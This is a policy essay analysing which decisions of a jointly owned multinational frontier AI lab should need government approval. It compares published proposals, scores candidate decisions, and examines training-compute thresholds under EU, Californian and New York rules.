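# Which Decisions of a Multinational Frontier AI Lab Should Require Government Approval

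## The proposed labs and the meaning of a reserved decision

A multinational frontier AI lab is one that several governments jointly own or oversee and that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Today, mostly American and Chinese companies do this work. The case for a joint lab usually starts with money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, though it calls these projections unreliable. Few mid-sized countries could sustain that spending alone. Other writers want a joint lab mainly to prevent any single country from having sole control of the most powerful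 systems.

A multinational frontier AI lab would have a management, made up of the director and staff who run it from day to day, and a council in which the member governments vote. Its founding members are the states that set it up and keep the strongest rights in it. A reserved decision is one that management may take only after the member governments have approved it. Management takes all other decisions itself, though it may have to tell the council about some of them. The list of reserved decisions is hard to write because a short list can leave governments owning a lab they do not control, while a long one makes researchers wait for several governments to approve their access to chips.

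### Whether such a lab exists

On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, a plan for something close to a multinational frontier AI lab. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the states will pool public computing power in a consortium, the consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit lab, and the lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, are to provide €800 million of that over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

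Press accounts differ on the lab's purpose. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* stresses research beyond today's language models, and HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* describes a public-private effort to produce start-ups. The scale is modest. The seven states are studying a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock.

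EFAI would be a multinational lab once its legal entities exist, but it is doubtful whether it will be a frontier lab. Libnanews reports no decision that the lab must refer back to the states. The founders also haven't settled the terms on which the lab will publish its models, and they have some months left to decide both questions. An earlier plan by France, Germany and the European Commission, which looks like EFAI's forerunner, moved slowly. The think-tank page CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026 and urged the founders to avoid decision by consensus. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, found that funding, location and leadership were still undecided that February.

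The EU also backs individual models. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) covers EUROPA, an open model in all 24 EU languages. Publicly funding a model is different from owning a lab jointly with other states. No government appears to have opened formal negotiations on the larger designs that follow.

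### The main proposals

People often call a multinational AI lab a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of such a lab and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. For someone drafting a list of reserved decisions, the most important feature of each proposal is how much it leaves for member governments to decide.

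The Abecassis memo proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members. The memo calls for speed and recommends member-state oversight combined with operational autonomy for the appointed leadership, but it does not specify which decisions belong to the member states and which to the leadership. The only choice it clearly gives the founding members is whether the lab licenses its models, runs them centrally for the members, releases them openly or combines these approaches.

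Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership, centred on the United States and including its allies, that would gather the largest training runs in a few heavily secured facilities. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more restrictive arrangement in 2023, in which the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else.

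*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, makes the joint lab part of a larger treaty system. It sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Systems in the first tier need no common rules, and those in the second need a licence. Only an international joint lab may build systems in the third, and nobody may build those in the fourth until better safeguards exist. A political council sets the boundaries between tiers, on the advice of a scientific commission. Governments therefore mainly decide how much risk is tolerable, which determines much about the lab. The main text does not specify which of the lab's own decisions would need a vote.

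In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project that would hire one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental and physical tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone, but its allies would have a say on a list of "major decisions". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from letting other countries influence a small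 number of decisions, and that keeping the number small makes the plan easier for Washington to accept.

MacAskill took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its founding agreements of 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent from other members, so in practice at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Intelsat took most of its decisions unanimously and had global coverage within five years. This is decent evidence that a list of reserved decisions need not paralyse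 a technical project, though it is weaker evidence about AI, where the stakes are higher and the military uses more important.

### From training to copying

MacAskill's list is easier to judge if you know the stages a model goes through. The first is a training run, one continuous effort to produce or substantially improve a model by computation. Thousands of chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training material. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs take months, and Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have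 released it.

The lab then tunes the model through smaller rounds of training, which teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The lab also trains the model to follow a constitution, or "model spec", a written statement of how the model should behave and whose wishes it should serve. Tuning has no natural end, since a lab can return to an old model a year later and give it new abilities.

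Staff usually start using the model well before outsiders do. This internal deployment can range from drafting emails to having the model write code and run experiments for its successor. External deployment, which most people call release, makes the model available to outside users while the weights stay on the lab's computers, so the lab can watch for misuse and switch the service off.

Copying the weights is a separate act with its own consequences. The lab might move a copy to a second data centre, hand one to a member government, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody could recall them.

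### MacAskill's list of major decisions

The draft treaty in Forethought's plan names nine major decisions, here in slightly plainer words:

1. Which lab gets the contract to develop AGI.
2. What limits apply to the model's constitution, for example that it may not make the model loyal to one country or one person.
3. When to deploy a model.
4. Whether to pass intellectual property, and the right to make money from it, to private companies.
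5. When to release a model's weights.
6. Whether to exclude a would-be member that is willing to pay and to follow the rules.
7. Whether a non-member is in "good standing", which entitles it to a share of the benefits.
8. Amendments to the treaty.
9. Enforcement of the project's agreements.

MacAskill's list is the most explicit in any of these proposals, though he presents it as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. Several items are well chosen, including the second, which would be easy to forget even though a model secretly loyal to one member would make the voting rules worthless.

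But only three of the nine concern a particular stage in the model's life: the constitution, deployment and the release of weights. The list omits the project's own training runs, which is odd because MacAskill wants those runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and his treaty would make members ask the project's permission for their own runs above 10^27 FLOP. It also omits automated AI research. Members who train large models outside the project must accept checks that they are not building systems able to take over AI research, but the list does not require a vote before the project builds such systems itself. Internal deployment is at best partly covered. "When to deploy a model" might include use inside the lab, but the draft does not define "deploy".

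MacAskill could reply that the list of nine items is not closed, since the treaty introduces it with the word "include". He could also point out that the treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, a document that ties safety measures to a model's tested abilities and needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. That policy could cover training and internal use if it were strict, but the draft doesn't specify how strict it must be. Under his voting rule, the United States can decide alone on anything that stays off the list.

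MacAskill's summary and draft treaty give different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The eight founders other than the United States hold 15 percent of the votes between them, and another 23 percent is for sale to newcomers. If non-founding countries bought 15 points of that, they and the United States would together hold 67 percent, enough under the draft treaty to pass a major decision against every other founder. Under the summary's rule the decision would fail, because only one of the nine founders would be in favour.

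Companies may also buy shares, but they get no votes, and the draft does not say whether their shares count in the total. If companies bought all 23 points and their shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. The summary's second condition fixes both problems, so a drafter who borrows from this plan should use that version. Neither version lets the allies overrule the United States, because no one can reach two-thirds without its votes.

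### Approval, notification, report, or nothing

Reserving a decision is the strongest of four levels of government involvement, because management must request the council's approval and wait for the answer. The second level is notification, where management tells the council about a decision but does not wait for consent. The third is periodic reporting, where the council receives a summary, for example every quarter, of many decisions that management has already taken. The fourth level, which covers nearly all decisions in any working laboratory, is for those that management does not report to the council at all.

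Belfield describes a similar set of steps for national regulators and private companies. At first a company would notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run beforehand, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Meanwhile, large data centres would report regularly on how customers use their chips. He expects the requirements to tighten as systems grow more capable. A joint lab could likewise move a kind of decision from notification to approval when the risk rises, or back when it falls. The risk assessment is a useful middle step because it makes the developer do the safety work and show it to the government, without making anyone wait for a vote.

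A hypothetical lab with nine founding members, as in MacAskill's plan, and 100,000 AI chips helps to put numbers on these differences. The chip count comes from Abecassis and colleagues, who expected the EU to have five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU opened its call for bids only on 30 July 2026. The call covers seven sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion is committed. Still, 100,000 chips is a sensible size for a lab that aims to compete. In about six weeks at full capacity, the lab would use as much chip time as EFAI hopes for in a year.

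Suppose the example lab's management wants to do four things: train a new model on 80,000 chips for 90 days (about 173 million chip-hours), give 200 more employees access to an unreleased model, tune an existing model on 500 chips for two days (24,000 chip-hours), and replace some failed chips. The rules could reasonably require approval for the first, notification of the second, a line in the quarterly report for the third, and nothing for the fourth. But if the list of reserved decisions included "all training", the tuning job would need the same vote as a run 7,200 times its size. If governments took 30 days to answer, the two-day job would take 32 days.

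## Deciding what belongs on the list

Nobody would want nine governments to vote on a two-day tuning job, and few people would let management publish a model's weights without asking anyone. The hard cases lie between these, and the published proposals give little help with them. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, lists nine major decisions but gives no test for whether others belong on the list. Six questions cover most of what matters in judging whether a decision should require government approval.

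### Six tests

The first consideration is whether the lab could undo the decision. Publishing weights is the clearest example of a decision it could not undo. Permanence matters so much because the council has less need to vote beforehand on a step it can stop afterwards. If management notifies the council of a reversible step and the council objects, the damage is limited to what happens before the council stops it.

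Another test is whether the decision affects people outside the lab. Suppose the lab releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and criminals use it against hospitals. The patients may well live in countries with no seat on the council. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argue in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that AI needs international rules partly because no country can keep the harms inside its borders. A vote by the member governments is an imperfect remedy because those patients would still have no say, but ministers, unlike a research director, at least answer to a public.

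A decision can also wreck the partnership without harming the rest of the world, by shifting power or benefits between the members. For example, management might give one member's intelligence agency a new model six months before the others get it. William MacAskill, in his plan for Forethought, worries about an extreme version, in which the United States seizes the data centres once the project has built AGI. He would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches. He would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, though he isn't sure this is technically feasible. The council needs some such way to enforce its votes on moving the weights, because otherwise one member could take them without its approval.

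How often a decision comes up matters because officials have limited attention. At 90 days each, the example lab can do about four large training runs a year, and nine governments can review four files properly. But the lab might tune models hundreds of times a year. If officials had to approve every tuning job, they would soon sign whatever the lab's staff gave them, and they might start approving large runs the same way.

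Both sides must also be able to observe the event that triggers a vote. Outsiders can observe the computation in a training run because it takes physical chips, which they can detect and count. A model's abilities are harder to establish. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which rewording the questions can change the results significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. If he is right, a pass is a decent reason to call a vote but a weaker reason to vote no.

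The last factor is how much harm a delay would do. If staff discover that a released model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, they should switch it off at once, and the rules should not make them wait for the council. For an ordinary release, the harm depends on how far ahead the lab is. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead freely downloadable ones by about three months for certain abilities and more than six months overall. A lab with a three-month lead would lose a third of it to a 30-day review.

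A decision is a candidate for government approval if it is permanent, harms outsiders or shifts power between members, and any one of these can be enough. A lighter requirement may be better if the decision comes up often, if it is unclear when the requirement would apply, or if delay would do damage. The lab could instead notify governments, or they could grant a general authorization, which is one approval that covers a whole class of future decisions on stated conditions.

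### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are rough judgments about the example lab. The last column is a starting point, because most of these decisions need a more precise definition before anyone could vote on them.

| Decision | Can the lab undo it? | Does it affect outsiders? | Does it shift power or benefits between members? | How often? | Clear trigger? | Cost of delay | Starting point |
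|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run on most of the chips | Partly | Later | Slightly | Up to 4 times a year | Yes | High | Approval |
| Tune an existing model | Yes | Rarely | No | Hundreds of times a year | Yes | Low per job | Report |
| Let staff use a new frontier model | Mostly | Possibly | Slightly | A few times a year | Yes | Medium | Approval for the most capable models, otherwise notification |
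| Let AI systems do most of the AI research | With difficulty | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | No | High | Approval, once the trigger is clear |
| Release a new frontier model | Partly | Yes | Somewhat | A few times a year | Yes | High | Approval |
| Give a non-member state access | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Low | Approval |
| Give a firm or researcher access | Mostly | Possibly | Slightly | Weekly | Yes | Low per request | General authorization |
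| Copy weights to another of the lab's sites | Yes | Only after a theft | Somewhat | Monthly | Yes | Medium | Notification |
| Give weights to a member government | No | Possibly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Low | Approval |
| Publish weights | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Low | Approval |
| Allow a military use | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Low, except in a crisis | Approval |
| Run a hazardous experiment | Not always | Possibly | No | A few times a year | Partly | Medium | Approval |
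| Change the direction of research | Yes | Slowly | Somewhat | Rarely | No | Medium | Notification |
| Loosen a safety threshold | Partly | Yes | Slightly | Rarely | Yes | Medium | Approval |
| Change the limits on a model's constitution | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Low | Approval |
| Pass intellectual property to a company | With difficulty | Somewhat | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Low | Approval |
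| Choose the company that builds the models | With difficulty | Slightly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Medium | Approval |
| Switch off a dangerous model | Yes | Protects them | Slightly | Rarely | Yes | Extreme | Management acts, then notifies |
| Replace failed chips | Yes | No | No | Daily | Yes | Low | Nothing |

Thirteen of these decisions start out as reserved, about as many as the fourteen that needed allied votes at Intelsat. They might produce two dozen votes a year. The list omits treaty amendments and the admission of members because management would never have power over them.

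The large training run is the most debatable of the thirteen. Management can stop a run halfway, and a half-trained model on a secure computer hurts nobody. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's 2023 approach, in which a safety board shared with Microsoft was part of the process for deciding on deployment rather than training. The case for a vote before training is that once a model exists, someone can steal it, and staff can start using it before any release.

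### What a review has to be worth

The cost of delay can be set against the benefit of a second look with a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a review corrects a wrong decision, *L* the loss that the correction avoids, *d* the days of delay and *c* the cost of each day. Review pays when

*p* × *L* > *d* × *c*

In a hypothetical case, a review delays a decision by 30 days, each day costs the lab $10 million, and the review has a 1 percent chance of changing the decision. Each review then costs the lab $300 million, whether or not it changes anything. Since only about one review in a hundred does, that review must prevent a loss of more than $30 billion to justify the cost of all hundred.

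The figure of $10 million a day is probably too high for a lab that can use its chips for other work while the council deliberates. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware of the leading AI cluster of 2025 cost $3 billion, or about $2 million a day if the owner writes it off over four years. The rest of the $10 million has to come from salaries, electricity and, above all, losing ground to competitors.

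Thirty billion dollars is a high threshold. At these figures, even the risk of wasting the entire $6.6 billion training run projected for 2028 wouldn't justify a review. It would take the risk of something worse, such as a model that cripples other countries' infrastructure.

Requiring approval for small decisions is also hard to justify, even though delaying them costs less. A tuning job on 500 chips uses half a percent of the example lab's chips, so a proportional estimate puts the cost of delay at $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million for 30 days. If a review had one chance in 10,000 of catching a serious mistake, the mistake would have to cost $15 billion to justify the delay, which is hard to imagine for most such jobs. Reviewing 200 of these jobs a year would cost $300 million in delay, as much as holding up the entire lab for a month. This is the main argument for a short list of rare, grave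 decisions.

The inequality also overstates the case for council review, because it assumes that governments never block a good decision. If there is a 0.5 percent chance that they wrongly refuse a release worth $10 billion, the expected cost of each review rises by $50 million, and the required loss rises from $30 billion to $35 billion.

A skeptic could fairly doubt these results because *p* is so uncertain. Nuclear engineers have a numerical target to work towards; Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody has comparable figures for a vote on an AI model. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals for governing AI and found no consensus on which techniques reduce the risks best, which makes it hard to say how often a review would catch a problem. The required loss is $3 billion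 if *p* is 10 percent and $300 billion if it is 0.1 percent.

Some losses, such as a dictatorship that rests on AI or a system that escapes human control, also can't be sensibly measured in money. If a drafter treats such a loss as unlimited, any decision with the slightest chance of contributing to it needs a vote, perhaps even replacing a chip. Management shouldn't choose the figures either, because the lab bears most of the losses from delay while strangers may bear most of the harm from an accident.

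Delay can even be a net benefit, although the inequality treats it as a loss. MacAskill argues in his Forethought plan that being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If safety staff use the 30 days to test the model, the wait may do more good than harm. The inequality is therefore better for ruling out weak candidates than for proving that a strong one belongs on the list.

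### How much say governments should have

MacAskill's case for a short list is partly about safety and partly about politics. According to Forethought, a short list keeps bureaucracy down and makes the plan easier for Washington to accept. The allies' votes guard against what he fears most, a single country controlling superintelligence. He expects a coalition to be safer than one democracy because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. This is a good argument for requiring government approval of decisions that shift power. It is a weaker guide to the rest of the list, since Washington's willingness to accept a list doesn't show that it covers the dangerous decisions.

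Abecassis and colleagues also want limited government involvement, to help countries that start from behind. They blame lengthy consensus processes for slowing some earlier multinational projects, and they think even successful models such as CERN and Airbus would need significant changes to move fast enough for AI. They still want governments to play a role, since they list weak coordination and short-term funding among the pitfalls to avoid. Their position makes most sense for a lab that is catching up. Delay hurts such a lab more, and its mistakes will probably do less damage because others have already built similar models. If the lab reached the frontier, more of its decisions should require government approval.

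Several treaty proposals would give governments much stronger powers. Scholefield and colleagues would have government safety institutes examine every model above a compute threshold during its development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused, and an international lab would get no exemption. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which they review, goes further by confining training above 10^23 FLOP to a joint laboratory and banning it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A joint lab under that treaty could not compete with today's leading companies, though the treaty's limits would apply to those companies too.

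Scholefield and colleagues are right to refuse the exemption, and I think many drafters would agree. Governments that have spent billions on a lab want it to succeed, so their votes on its council are no substitute for an inspector with nothing invested in it. But the inspector would have to rely on the same immature tests as everyone else.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a corporate alternative to a joint lab, in which companies develop AGI and investors around the world, including foreign governments, can buy shares. Bostrom calls it basically the status quo and offers it for comparison, without a very high level of conviction. Its appeal is that company law and property rights already exist, whereas a new international body might take years to set up. When technology moves fast, much also depends on executives' judgment, and officials could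 follow events through regular meetings or from positions inside the company.

This model still requires government approval, but only from the host country, which could block a product or halt development until the company met its safety standards. Other governments would have their votes as shareholders and whatever rules they could enforce at home. That might satisfy a country that wants a return on its money, but one that wants a say over dangerous releases would do better with a seat on a council.

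### Three objections

Critics of government approval complain most often about delay. Keeping the list short answers much of this complaint, and the lab can reduce delay further by sending its evidence to the council while safety tests are still running. In the Forethought plan, MacAskill proposes building a large lead. He wants outsized training runs partly so that the project can stop at crucial points, and he accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. That is a serious drawback, and the objection still mostly holds for a lab that starts behind, because it can't build a lead.

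A government might also delay a safe release to win a data centre or a trade concession. Voting rules can limit this, as Intelsat's did by lowering the voting threshold for some decisions after 60 days. The lower threshold, 8.5 percent, was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, as Forethought points out. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely, and the United States still needed an ally. The rules could also require any government that votes no to give a written reason related to the model's risks. Some governments would invent one, but a weak written reason would at least embarrass them.

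The most serious objection is that approval concentrates power over AI in governments, which already have armies and police. MacAskill himself lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of an international project compared with regulated private companies. The best protection is to let the council reject management's proposals but not give management orders. Governments may then block a good model, but they can't use the list to turn one against their opponents.

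MacAskill's design offers incomplete protection, because shortening the list to save time would leave more decisions to the United States alone. The list should include any decision that shifts power between members, even if requiring approval causes serious delays.

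## Approving training runs

Before a large training run, management decides how many chips to use and for how long, so it can tell the council how much computation to expect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a detailed method for counting computation under the EU's AI Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission wrote them for companies that sell models, but a joint lab could adopt most of the method unchanged.

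### Counting the computation

The Commission's simplest method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and *U* the utilization, the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. Suppose each of the example lab's 100,000 chips can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilization. The lab then does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 per day. That chip speed is realistic, since the Commission uses nearly the same figure for the H100, a common Nvidia chip, though it assumes 50 percent utilization. With these figures, the 90-day run on 80,000 chips takes about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the two-day tuning job takes about 3.5 × 10^22.

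An inspector can also check management's figure without trusting the chip records, by estimating the computation from the model. For many language models, the computation is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training material. A model with a trillion weights would need about 41 trillion tokens to use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token.

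The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If the threshold is 10^26, a run that management estimates in good faith at 8 × 10^25 could exceed it. The simplest remedy is to require approval for any estimate above 7.7 × 10^25, because adding 30 percent to that gives 10^26.

### What to include

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. It also includes several kinds of work that a careless definition would leave out.

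In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights, so the approval rule should count both. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, explicitly counts computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

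Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. If a model writes 100 answers and the lab trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation used to write all 100. It doesn't count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because a developer may not be able to tell that data from other public text. A joint lab should drop this exception for data it generated itself. Otherwise, management could lower the count by publishing the data before training on it.

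Fine-tuning is harder to handle. If the count is cumulative, a model that has passed the threshold stays above it, and even the two-day tuning job would need a vote. Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example lab's large model, a third is 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 days at the lab's full capacity. That seems too generous for a joint lab. The Commission chose the figure to settle who is responsible for a modified model, and it admits that few modifications currently reach it. A tenth, or about a week at full capacity, would be a safer starting point, though it is also a guess. The lab should add up all the tuning since the council's last vote on the model, so that ten small jobs count the same as one large job.

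Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model, so a lab could use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train the larger model and 10^25 to train a smaller one with many of the same abilities, and the smaller one would count as a 10^25 FLOP model. New York's RAISE Act originally closed this gap. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature later removed that provision.

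A joint lab could restore the clause with little extra work. If an hour on one chip costs $2, then $5 million buys about one day of the example lab's computing time, so the clause wouldn't cover small experiments. The council could also approve the expected students together with their teacher, since a student usually can't do much that its teacher can't. It would then need a separate vote only if the teacher came from outside the lab or management hadn't listed the student in the plan.

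The Commission also doesn't count safety tests or experiments that researchers run only to learn something. Excluding safety tests is clearly right, because a lab that had to count them would have a reason to run fewer. The exclusion for experiments is easier to abuse, so management should have to log any large experiment.

Scholefield and colleagues note some disagreement about whether the computation a model uses to answer questions should count toward a threshold. Models can do better on hard problems when they use more computation to answer, so counting only training computation understates what some of them can do. But if the computation used for answers also counted, heavy public use would eventually push almost any model over a threshold, even if the model itself hadn't changed. It makes more sense to account for the effect of longer computation in the capability tests.

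### The thresholds in current texts

The EU has the lowest of the main legal thresholds. As of 27 July 2026, the AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Because companies allocate chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. A company may therefore notify the Commission before the run, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

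When a company argues that its model is an exception, the Commission follows rules worth copying. The company has the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and it can't cite safeguards it has added or plans to add. A joint lab's council should likewise vote on every run that requires its approval, and it can consider good safeguards as a reason to approve when it votes.

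California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A drafter should not copy the revenue test, because a lab funded by government contributions might have almost no revenue.

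| Text | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers | Time for the example lab to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, then risk assessment, incident reports and security duties | 3 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A published safety framework and reports to the state | 29 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours | 29 days |
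| MacAskill's draft treaty | 10^27 | Approval by the international project | 289 days |

Only the draft treaty requires approval, which applies to members' own training runs outside the project. Lawmakers have mostly moved away from such strong powers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds broad agreement on safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and mitigation, while the strictest American bills failed. California lets companies design their own safety practices and has the state check their claims, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

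This argument against approval in a joint lab is weaker than it looks. A state that licenses private training runs restricts what companies do with their own money, while the member governments of a joint lab would be voting on how to spend theirs, much as a company's board votes on a new factory. But the laws do leave drafters with no working example of an approval threshold for AI training to copy.

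Several treaty proposals would set much lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^21 FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^24 from Robert Trager and co-authors, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. The example lab would pass 10^21 in 25 seconds and 10^24 in seven hours. Those thresholds would be useless for triggering votes in a lab that routinely trains large models, though they might suit a treaty meant to catch secret projects anywhere in the world.

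At full capacity, the example lab does about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of computation a year, enough for 126 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, twelve of 10^26 or one of 10^27. A threshold of 10^25 could require a vote every three days, while a threshold of 10^27 would not cover even the lab's largest run, which uses 80,000 chips for 90 days. The best of the three for a lab of this size is 10^26, because it would cover all four of the large runs the lab can fit into a year and nothing much shorter than a month. Smaller runs may require only notification.

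It would also cover large but narrow models, such as one that forecasts the weather, which the American and European definitions leave out. Exempting them isn't worth the argument over what counts as narrow. Few such models will use a month of the lab's time, and the council would probably want to hear about one that did.

### How efficiency wears a threshold down

Better algorithms let a lab reach the same ability with less computation. If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a fixed ability falls ninefold in two years, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25. The example lab could train it in a little over three days without a council vote.

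Tripling is only an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Efficiency gain per year | Cut in computation after two years | What a 10^26 model would then take | Time for the example lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days |
| 5 times | 25 times | 4 × 10^24 | 28 hours |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10^24 | 7 hours |

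Much faster gains are conceivable if AI systems take over AI research. MacAskill's plan for Forethought describes a scenario in which political leaders take seriously the possibility of a 100,000-fold improvement within one year. With that improvement, the example lab could match today's 10^27 model in about four minutes, and no computation threshold would work. This is a reason to have a capability trigger as well, and to monitor the model's ability to do AI research in particular.

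When efficiency improves at more ordinary rates, regular revision of the threshold is enough. Miotti and Wasil want states to review it at least once a year, while Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. With efficiency tripling each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by about a sixth in two months, well within the Commission's 30 percent margin for error, and by a little over 40 percent in six months. A review twice a year therefore seems about right, provided the lab can call an extra one after a breakthrough.

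Such reviews are easily delayed, as the EU's experience shows. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and an internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass 10^25. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

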